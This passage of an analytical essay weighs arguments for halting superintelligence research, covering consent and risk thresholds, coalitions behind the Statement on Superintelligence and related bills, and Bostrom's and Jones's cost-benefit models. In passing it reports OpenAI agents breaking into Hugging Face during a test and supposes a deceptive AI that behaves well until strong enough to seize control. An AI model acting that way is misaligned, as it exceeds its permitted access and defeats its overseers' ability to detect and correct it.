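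According to another of HSE's figures, a person's chance of dying each year from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100. A single 1 per cent risk of extinction would therefore add about as much to someone's chance of death as one more ordinary year of life. A defender of the companies could use this comparison to make the risk sound much less alarming, but few people would let a neighbour double their chance of dying this year so that he could finish an invention.

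### Where to put the threshold

A rule against all unconsented risk would prohibit ordinary activities such as driving. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that there is always some chance that a driver's brakes will fail or that an electronic appliance will start a fire. Häggström adds that crossing a street could conceivably set off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would not object to a system with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Premise 2 is therefore limited to *serious* risks, and its defenders need to say how large a risk must be to count as serious.

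HSE treats a 1 in a million chance of death a year as broadly acceptable. But if the danger is extinction, even this risk comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure very seriously but won't forbid such a risk on that basis, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development because he hopes AI will protect us from other dangers. He calls the largest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

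Häggström warns that such a limit must not apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Extinction would then be more likely than not, even though no company had exceeded the limit. A threshold has to cover all the companies' activities combined, and each company could then blame the others for using up the allowance.

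Once there is a threshold, the argument depends on a probability, just as the risk argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute's median figures for a catastrophe by 2030 are 1 per cent with rapid progress and 0.08 per cent with slow progress. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of us at random, at some point in the four and a half years to the end of 2030, each person's risk would be about 1 in 4,500 a year with rapid progress, more than twice HSE's limit, and about 1 in 56,000 with slow progress, well within it. A larger death toll would raise both figures, but whether AI companies violate anyone's rights would still depend on how fast AI improves.

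A threshold like HSE's takes no account of benefits, so using one doesn't reduce the consent argument to a calculation of expected value. If the risk is above the limit, a company can't defend itself by promising to cure cancer. Opponents of AI therefore need to show only that the risk exceeds something like 1 in 10,000 a year, not that the harm outweighs the good. Many people who are optimistic about AI already believe the risk is that high.

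Defenders can also say more about why driving is permissible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Drivers endanger one another, and most people benefit from roads even if they don't drive. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot runs the same risk of extinction as Altman, but he has no say in what OpenAI does and may benefit little from it. Endörfer asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society. One natural answer is compensation, but nobody would be left to receive it after extinction.

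### Whether anyone may presume consent

The farmer might gain a great deal, however. If AI brings better medicine to everyone, each person may be better off with the gamble than without it. Consider someone who expects to live another 40 years and faces an immediate 1 per cent risk of extinction. If AI would otherwise give her *g* extra years, the gamble leaves her life expectancy unchanged when:

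0.99 × (40 + *g*) = 40

*g* ≈ 0.4 years, or about five months

If AI would extend her life by more than five months, she gains on balance. An ex ante contractualist could then argue that she has no reasonable objection and that we may presume her consent. Nick Bostrom similarly compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

But surgery still requires the patient's consent. Doctors presume it only when a patient is unconscious and treatment can't wait. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would almost certainly save her life, and doctors respect the refusal even if they think it foolish. People alive today can say whether they accept the risks of AI research, so nobody should presume their consent. They may also care about things other than their own life expectancy, such as whether their children will outlive them.

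It is also unclear whether everyone would gain. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) imagines an AI with a 99% chance of bringing its owners enormous wealth and power and a 1% chance of killing everyone, and suggests that many people might still switch it on. Those people would get most of the benefits, but everyone would bear the same risk. We can hardly presume that people who bear the risk without sharing the benefits would consent to it.

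The comparison with surgery also has a weakness that helps the companies. A patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, but anyone who refuses the gamble on superintelligence refuses it for everyone, including a man with a fatal disease who would accept almost any odds. He could complain that nobody asked him about the stop either. Advocates of consent can answer that withholding a possible cure is different from endangering him, and that his illness doesn't entitle him to gamble with a stranger's life. Most people accept this reasoning when a patient needs someone else's kidney. A consequentialist won't accept the distinction between withholding a cure and endangering him, because the man dies in both cases.

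### Who could consent for humankind

If everyone has to consent, any one person can veto the work. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Most of the technology that made the world richer would have failed this test. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, argues that a universal veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people, while anything less leaves some people unable to opt out and so shouldn't be called informed consent.

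Governments therefore rarely ask for individual consent to public risks. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* tells decision makers to consult people about their concerns and give them good information. Häggström wants more than consultation. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know a good deal about it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

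A vote can stop a dangerous technology even at a late stage. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in 1978. About 50.5 per cent voted against starting the plant, and it never opened. But Austrians were voting on a plant in their own country. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American election could not authorise a risk to everyone else.

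Even a world referendum would leave a large minority exposed to the danger against its will. A majority has no right to vote to play Russian roulette with the minority's lives. A vote on AI would be fairer, since yes voters would face the same danger as no voters. But more than two billion people are children, who would not have a vote. Parents may consent to an operation their child needs, but it is doubtful that this lets them accept a chance of her death so that adults can have a more advanced economy.

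Some proposals to stop AI give consent a smaller role. The 2025 statement against superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions for lifting a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt the most dangerous work until developers can do it safely.

The most defensible version of the consent argument is probably Häggström's, which requires legitimate collective approval instead of each person's consent. It gives up the strict right in premise 2, because people who voted no would still have to bear the risk. But it still rules out companies deciding for themselves, as they do now. It also requires them to stop before the vote, because the Austrians could leave a finished reactor switched off, but people may not be able to do the same with a superintelligence.

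## The case for joining several grounds in one campaign

Hoel's axiom, Soares's forecast and Häggström's demand for a vote all lead to the same immediate conclusion, that companies should not be building superintelligence now. The three men could sign a petition for that stop today and go on disagreeing about the rest, whereas settling on one reason before campaigning together might take years of argument.

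### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under the same basic rules for generations. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group accepts the rules for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook, without having to accept the other groups' premises. His main example is religious toleration, which a believer may support because she thinks faith is worthless unless people come to it freely, and an atheist may support because he thinks people should run their own lives.

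Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. He thought Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on these terms, and that either would have suppressed the other once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a change in the balance of power, because each side thinks toleration is right.

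In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often agree about what to do in a particular case without agreeing on a general theory that explains it. For example, they may pass a law to protect an endangered species even though some think we have duties to nature, others worry about the stability of the ecosystem, and others hope that an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. Sunstein thought leaving the theory unstated was often a virtue, partly because the people who lose a case then lose only that case, and nobody tells them that their deepest beliefs are false.

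A campaign to stop AI research is closer to Sunstein's model, since its members need to agree on one measure, not on the basic principles of a just society. But Rawls's question about whether each party would stay if circumstances changed is still worth asking of any alliance.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt at such an alliance began on 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg Law reported it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

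People who agree on little else signed the statement calling for a prohibition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures in the early days and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Another page from the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 beside the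 statement, so the total may be much higher.

Their reasons differ, as Sunstein would expect. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity" and speaks of dignity and justice. Moore calls superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains that companies will use AI to groom children and sell advertising. Stuart Russell asks only for adequate safety measures, because the developers themselves admit a significant chance of extinction.

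The demand itself contains no reason. In an introductory paragraph, the institute lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to extinction, but doesn't rank them. The demand's two conditions fit some grounds better than others. Scientific agreement about safety would address the argument from danger, and public buy-in would address the argument from consent, but neither would address Hoel's original objection that strong AI is immoral in itself.

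Someone with Hoel's axiom could still sign, because the statement calls for a ban "not lifted before" two conditions are met. A signatory can insist on both conditions and still oppose superintelligence after developers have met them. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this, but it makes the text unusually easy to sign.

The signatories also leave open who would decide that scientists agree, how large a majority would be enough, and whether "the public" means Americans or everyone. They disagree about what they have asked for. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in the same press release that experts want to ban superintelligence. By this report's definitions, they have asked for a moratorium.

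### What followed it

The Future of Life Institute then tried to get a similar alliance to agree on much more. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), faith groups, trade unions, conservative broadcasters and progressive organisations wrote a declaration of 33 principles together and ratified it in New Orleans. By 23 November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

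Besides the prohibition on superintelligence, the principles include labels for AI-generated content, protection for children, and criminal penalties for some executives. One principle would forbid both legal personhood for AI and the design of any AI that deserved it. A person loyal to humankind could accept this principle to keep AI from becoming a rival to humans, and Schwitzgebel could accept it to avoid creating slaves. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American unions, signed the principles and added a supplement in which it calls work "an essential element of human dignity".

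The demand has since reached the British Parliament, where the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and that the government called it the wrong approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

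In Washington, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly conference on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and announced his bill with Casar eight days later. Popular video makers make a milder request in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, asking for a global slowdown through international agreements. They mention scams, deepfakes and children's use of algorithms as well as the chance that AI could end humanity.

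So the strategy has been good at collecting names and at putting the demand before legislators. It has not yet produced a law.

### Where the allies part

If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe and the public wanted one, Yoshua Bengio, who talks of what we must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", would presumably be content to go ahead. Moore might still oppose it, since he also thinks such machines are immoral.

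Some of this mismatch already exists among supporters of the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who backs the bill although he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right" as well as extremely wrong. His reason seems to support a ban only while nobody can tell which will happen.

Advocates of joining grounds can reply that an alliance needn't be permanent. Homeowners and birdwatchers can oppose a motorway together, even if a tunnel would satisfy the homeowners but still drain the marsh. If someone ever proves that superintelligence is safe, the allies can argue then about whether research should resume, having avoided extinction in the meantime. This reply is convincing for people who expect such a proof to take decades.

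But an alliance can also break up long before anything is proven safe, because companies can satisfy its members one at a time. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which supports the Pro-Human Declaration, ended a long strike in 2023 after film studios agreed, among other things, to rules on digital copies of performers. A union may reasonably accept such a deal, but the deal doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. Campaigners who recruit people through their grievances should expect to lose some of them when somebody settles those grievances.

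The allies disagree even sooner about narrow AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues from the danger of extinction in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He says his demand is "not about AI in general", which he considers vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. Leo XIV, by contrast, wants governments to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute won't concede that the adoption of AI is inevitable, which is reasonable from its members' point of view, because a self-driving lorry can put a driver out of work even if it poses no extinction risk.

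A joint campaign can limit these disagreements by keeping its shared demand narrow. A union organiser and a general can both sign a text that mentions only superintelligence, then lobby against each other over military drones. The Pro-Human Declaration shows how hard it is to agree on more. Few people would endorse all 33 principles as written, and in the Future of Life Institute's text the signatories only "agree with the spirit" of them. Their support therefore gives a legislator little guidance when a principle about liberty conflicts with one about protecting children.

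### Choosing a ground for its effect

Some philosophers want a ban on AI research because they fear extinction, but they choose their public arguments purely for strategic reasons. They ask which events or grievances would persuade everyone else.

Part of the background is a puzzle from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk:

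1. AI will sooner or later have a serious safety failure.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do something they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore nobody should provide the safety measures.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. An optimist could reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The reply is that every safety measure depends on fallible people, such as the programmers who write it and the officials who enforce it, and that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and readers are invited to decide which premise to give up.

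In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo describe an argument from "AI Survival Stories", by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein. The paper argues that people rarely support a ban on something that hasn't visibly hurt anyone, so engineers who prevent small accidents also remove the warnings that might have led governments to act. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use one of them to win a ban on dangerous research.

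An invented example shows why this might tempt a consequentialist. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people, and the ban that followed would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Then:

expected lives saved = 8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000

This is eight times the number of deaths. But the 10,000 never agreed to die for the campaign, and the benefit depends on a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm on these terms, and they find no argument for it in the proposal. Advocates who accuse AI companies of gambling with people's lives without consent would find it especially hard to defend. They could reply that failing to prevent an accident is different from causing one. That may excuse a bystander, but it is a bad excuse for a safety engineer, as it would be for a lifeguard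 who let a swimmer drown to get the beach closed.

The plan might also fail. Companies could describe a small accident as a glitch they have already fixed, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. A deceptive AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, and then nobody would get a warning.

Events in 2026 weaken the case for letting accidents happen. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and campaigners didn't have to let it happen. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents Sobel's bill as following that attack and similar incidents. Accidents can evidently serve as warnings even while engineers are trying to prevent them. Goldstein and his colleagues could answer that the bill is unlikely to pass, as they would expect after an accident that killed nobody.

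### Labour unrest as the lever

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be angry, and some will see no point in retraining for jobs that AI may take next. Unions could turn this anger into a demand for a worldwide ban on the most advanced research. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch than a single accident, and unions have far more members than AI safety groups do. Owners of small businesses might join them if AI threatened their livelihoods too.

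This plan depends heavily on how fast jobs disappear. If they disappear slowly, new ones have time to emerge, governments can quiet discontent with small concessions, and people who lose theirs tend to blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

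Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan is ethically dubious, but think it better than exploiting accidents. They argue that society already lets firms replace workers with machines if they follow basic procedures such as giving notice, because almost everyone gains from automation in the long run. This defence overlooks why the harm happens. A factory owner who buys a robot wants cheaper goods and would be just as pleased if the redundant workers found better jobs the next day. The campaigners would be disappointed, because their plan needs the workers to suffer. Similarly, a landlord may raise the rent, but a tenants' union would betray tenants if it secretly lobbied for higher rents to attract members.

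Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that unemployed experts might use AI for terrorism, that economic turmoil might bring authoritarians to power, and that international tension might make a treaty harder to reach or even lead to war. A critic could add that unrest will come too late, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model before businesses have adopted the previous one. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors won't pay for ever larger models unless the earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible, though investors have often paid for years of losses in the hope of a monopoly.

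A movement about jobs could also achieve its aim without stopping AI research. If a government gave displaced workers a generous income, many would reasonably leave the movement, and the research would continue. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan gives campaigners a reason to oppose that income, but opposing it would put them against the workers they claim to be helping.

### Premises the campaigner doesn't hold

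Campaigners who have done nothing to prevent automation will also find it hard to organise workers against it. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine a division of labour in which some members of the AI safety community speed up automation while others build alliances with the unions. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out, which would make the strategy self-defeating. The plan would also manipulate the workers, since it works only while they don't know about it.

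A campaigner can honestly appeal to a premise she doesn't share. An atheist who fears extinction and is invited to speak at a church could say, "You believe that people are made in God's image, and I think that gives you a reason to oppose this." Rawls called this reasoning from *conjecture* in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), and required the speaker to be sincere and not manipulative. If the atheist instead pretended to share the belief, she would be lying, even if her conclusion were true. The lie would also be dangerous for this movement, which asks people to trust experts about a risk they can't check for themselves. A congregation that caught her lying about her faith would have good reason to doubt what she told them about extinction.

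Most real cases fall in between. ControlAI campaigns mainly about extinction, but the bill it drafted for Sobel defines superintelligence by the serious damage it could do to the UK's security. This is honest if the drafters believe both that superintelligence could kill everyone and that it could overpower a government. An MP on a defence committee will want to hear about the second. Miotti gives both reasons in the same article, so readers don't have to guess his motives.

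A campaign should be more candid with its allies than with its audiences, because allies risk their own money and reputation on it. A union that joins to protect jobs would want to know if its partners plan to stop campaigning once AI is safe, even if AI still takes those jobs. In fairness, the partners should tell the union at the start. The Future of Life Institute came fairly close to this when its press release listed the signatories' conflicting reasons together, so that each could read what the others wanted.

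### When religious language repels

Religious language can win over people who are unmoved by forecasts, but it can also offend believers. In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, James Poulos, an editor at the American conservative outlet, objects on religious grounds to the name Hoel took from *Dune*. He points out that in the fiction humans irradiated the Earth to destroy the machines. He argues that Western religious wars followed a similar pattern for five hundred years. Each side thought the struggle so important that it justified any means, and the result was mass slaughter and steadily more powerful weapons. He thinks Christians who call for another holy war show too little faith that God will deal with evil.

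Poulos's own argument is also an example of the problem he describes. He portrays Islam as a religion of submission whose God has no family bond with people, which would probably drive away many Muslims who might otherwise support a stop. A secular reader may be puzzled that he treats a question about computers as one about theology.

Hoel could truthfully reply that he borrowed the name from a novel and was asking for laws, not a war, but campaigners can't control what a word like "jihad" brings to mind. Poulos says people have asked him since 2021 when the real one would begin. A better reply is that Poulos objects to holy war much more than to stopping. He wants people to press the "off" button "freely and willingly", out of love for the humanity God gave them. Glenn Beck, who is also at Blaze Media, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which mentions neither God nor jihad. Believers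 can explain their signatures to their congregations in whatever terms they like, as long as those terms are kept out of the shared text.

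## Whether weighing costs and benefits supports a stop

A union leader and a researcher who fears extinction can campaign together for a stop without agreeing on why they want it, but the difference matters when an opponent points to the benefits of AI. If those benefits outweigh the danger, someone who objects only to the danger has to drop the demand or add another moral premise, such as Häggström's requirement of collective approval.

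Whether the benefits do outweigh the danger depends heavily on whether one takes an impersonal or a person-affecting view.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

With advanced enough technology, an enormous number of happy people could live across the part of the universe that we can reach. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each year of delay in developing this technology is an extremely large loss, because the people who could have lived that year never do. He still concluded that utilitarians should try to make this future as likely as possible rather than bring it about as soon as possible.

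An invented example shows why. Suppose that civilisation could last for a billion years and that each year would be equally valuable. A year's delay loses one of those years. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

A utilitarian should then accept a delay of up to about ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely. On these figures, almost any temporary stop that lowers the risk is worthwhile, but a permanent ban might not be, since people may never reach other stars without advanced AI.

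Calculations like this can justify almost anything. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls a later paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million human lives or more. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking such reasoning literally.

### If AI took our place

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argued in 2025 that the astronomical waste argument works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a future civilisation, but an AI that did so might build one itself, and the artificial minds in it might lead good lives. A utilitarian, who cares about well-being regardless of who has it, should regret the human deaths but needn't think that the astronomical future has been lost. Barnett compares the change to one generation dying and another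 taking over. He concludes that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future usually rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

His objection works only if AI successors would be at least as good as human ones. Suppose that an AI civilisation would be worth 90 per cent as much as a human one. Lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point would then gain:

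0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × 1,000,000,000 years = 1,000,000 years

A utilitarian should still accept a delay of a million years. If the AI civilisation would be worth 110 per cent as much as ours, she should welcome the takeover and try to hasten it. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on whether our successors would be better or worse than us, and very little on the size of the difference. Barnett thinks nobody knows which they would be, and that it would be foolish to base a policy on a guess with a 51 per cent chance of being right. He prefers to ask how a delay would affect people now alive, which is easier to estimate.

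Some of Barnett's critics replied that an AI probably won't care about most of what humans care about, so a universe run by AI would be worse by human values. Barnett asked whose values they meant, since humans disagree about values too. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to show how arbitrary the argument sounds. The critics answered that we share much more with our grandchildren, through genes and upbringing, than we would with an AI. Barnett pointed out that real AI systems learn from human data. This is true, but it may not make them care about what we care about, since a system could learn what people value without coming to share those values.

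Another critic expected an AI that seized control by force to be a worse successor than one people had designed after long thought. This reply is stronger because it doesn't assume that human values are best. An AI willing to kill eight billion people might treat other artificial minds just as badly.

Critics also suggested delaying until we know more about what AI will value. Barnett replied that uncertainty is no more a reason to delay than to hurry, because a delay might keep humans in charge permanently when AI would have done better. But a mistaken delay is much easier to correct than mistaken haste, because people who stay in charge can still decide to create successors later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. Barnett could say that people would never step aside, however good their successors might be. He may be right, but his case would then depend on that prediction.

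Barnett does accept that two utilitarian concerns would justify delaying AI if delay made the outcome in question less likely. AI might not be conscious, in which case a universe full of it would contain no well-being, or a misaligned AI might cause immense suffering. But he complains that advocates of delay seldom argue for either. Many of them accept *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, which suggests that an AI could be conscious. Soares, however, expects a takeover to leave a universe with little or no conscious experience. If he is right, the astronomical waste argument supports a stop without any special preference for humans.

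One critic instead defended that preference, arguing that people now alive want humanity to continue and that an AI nobody has built has no wishes to weigh against theirs. Barnett replied that people care more about their own lives and families, and spend little of their income on distant generations. But how people spend their money is weak evidence of what they want for humanity. Someone who saved half his wages in 1900 could have done almost nothing with the money to help humanity survive, so spending it on his children didn't show that he was indifferent.

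An advocate of a stop could also accept Barnett's charge and, like Bernard Williams, defend siding with humans. The argument would then depend on both expected value and a further moral premise, loyalty to humankind.

### Counting only people now alive

Barnett thinks that people now alive have good reason to want AI sooner unless they expect it to kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in much more detail. He takes the person-affecting view for the sake of analysis and leaves the impersonal view for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades.

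Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will add many healthy years. The best time to operate depends partly on whether a better surgeon is likely to become available.

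The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let L₀ be the average number of years that people have left without superintelligence, L₁ the number they would have if it went well, and p the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Then:

expected years if people launch it = (1 − p) × L₁

expected years if they never do = L₀

The two are equal when:

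p = 1 − L₀/L₁

Launching superintelligence increases life expectancy if the risk of dying from it is below the break-even level. For example, if people have 40 years left without it and would have 400 if they survived the launch, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/400, or 90 per cent.

Bostrom also uses 40 years for L₀, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. For L₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, and the break-even risk is:

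1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that AI would nearly abolish ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom has warned against reading the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable risk. The model shows only under what conditions life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for who would get the extra years, and it treats the thousandth year of someone's life as no less valuable than the fiftieth. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

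One of Bostrom's critics asks us to imagine killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet average life expectancy would be the same if everyone instead took a 97 per cent risk of extinction for a chance to live that long, and the killing would at least leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. Both are good reasons to find the killing worse, but neither appears in a calculation of life expectancy. If he needs them to explain what is wrong with the killing, we can't judge the gamble by life expectancy alone either.

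### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In practice people can also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting makes sense until the benefit of a little more safety no longer exceeds the loss from those deaths. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk shrinks, the formulas in his appendix imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

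(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.051, which gives:

(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.051) ≈ 0.32

If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent, people should wait about nine years for it to fall to 32 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, they should launch immediately.

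The result is very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent a year comes from giving everyone the same risk of death and an average of 40 years to live. But only about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, because most of those alive are far from old age. At that rate, people should wait about 29 years, until the risk has fallen to 12 per cent. That is probably too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The best delay in this example is likely between 9 and 29 years.

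Bostrom then adds several complications:

- If people care less about years further in the future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them and they should usually wait longer.
- If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner.
- Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Allowing for this caution makes waiting more attractive.
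- People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.
- If other medical advances were about to slow ageing, a long delay would cost far fewer lives. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 per cent fall in the rate of age-related decline, after which people could wait 50 years at a cost that now buys less than ten.

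Safety research may also speed up once a system exists, because engineers can test it and even use it in their research. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest in the first weeks and months, then to slow. He therefore suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing before anyone uses it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would often last between a few months and a few years, and should last longer if tests keep going badly.

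This advice assumes that a superintelligence will stay contained while engineers study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a far more capable system might cause a catastrophe before anyone decides to deploy it. If so, much of the danger comes before Bostrom wants to slow down, and his model gives too little weight to stopping earlier.

Bostrom also worries that a badly designed pause could make things worse. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. These worries are all forecasts about how people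 would carry out a stop, so a better design could address some of them.

### When the benefit is money

Longer life accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's model. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk would be worth taking if AI mainly made people richer. He imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. Society must decide how long to run it before shutting it down for good.

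An American's average yearly spending is about $40,000. From the amounts people accept to run small risks of death, economists infer that a year of life is worth around $250,000, or roughly six times as much. If *v* is this ratio, *g* is the extra growth from a year of AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction, society should keep running the AI as long as:

δ × *v* < *g*

With a 1 per cent risk and 10 per cent growth, it should stop when *v* reaches 10. As people get richer they value life more relative to extra spending, so *v* rises and the gamble becomes less attractive. How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

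Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which is called logarithmic utility. On this assumption, incomes must grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. If extra money loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies, there is a limit to how much well-being money can add, and *v* reaches 10 after much less growth. Jones measures how fast extra money loses its value with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more averse to risk.

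| Yearly risk of extinction | γ | Years of running the AI | Final income compared with today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | The same | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, society should shut the AI down immediately even with logarithmic utility, because 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which exceeds 0.10. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. They still show that a small disagreement about the danger can determine whether society should run the AI for 40 years or shut it down immediately.

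The number of future people does not affect these results. It cancels out because each of them gains from growth and loses from extinction. This is compatible with the astronomical waste argument because Jones asks a different question. In his model, a society that shuts down AI gives up further growth forever. A temporary stop would only postpone that growth, so it would be much easier to justify.

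Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. However rich people become, they can spend only so much in one lifetime, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. He finds that AI that lowers death rates could justify a large risk of extinction even for cautious people. Much of the disagreement between cautious economists and Bostrom is therefore about whether AI will mainly raise incomes or defeat ageing.

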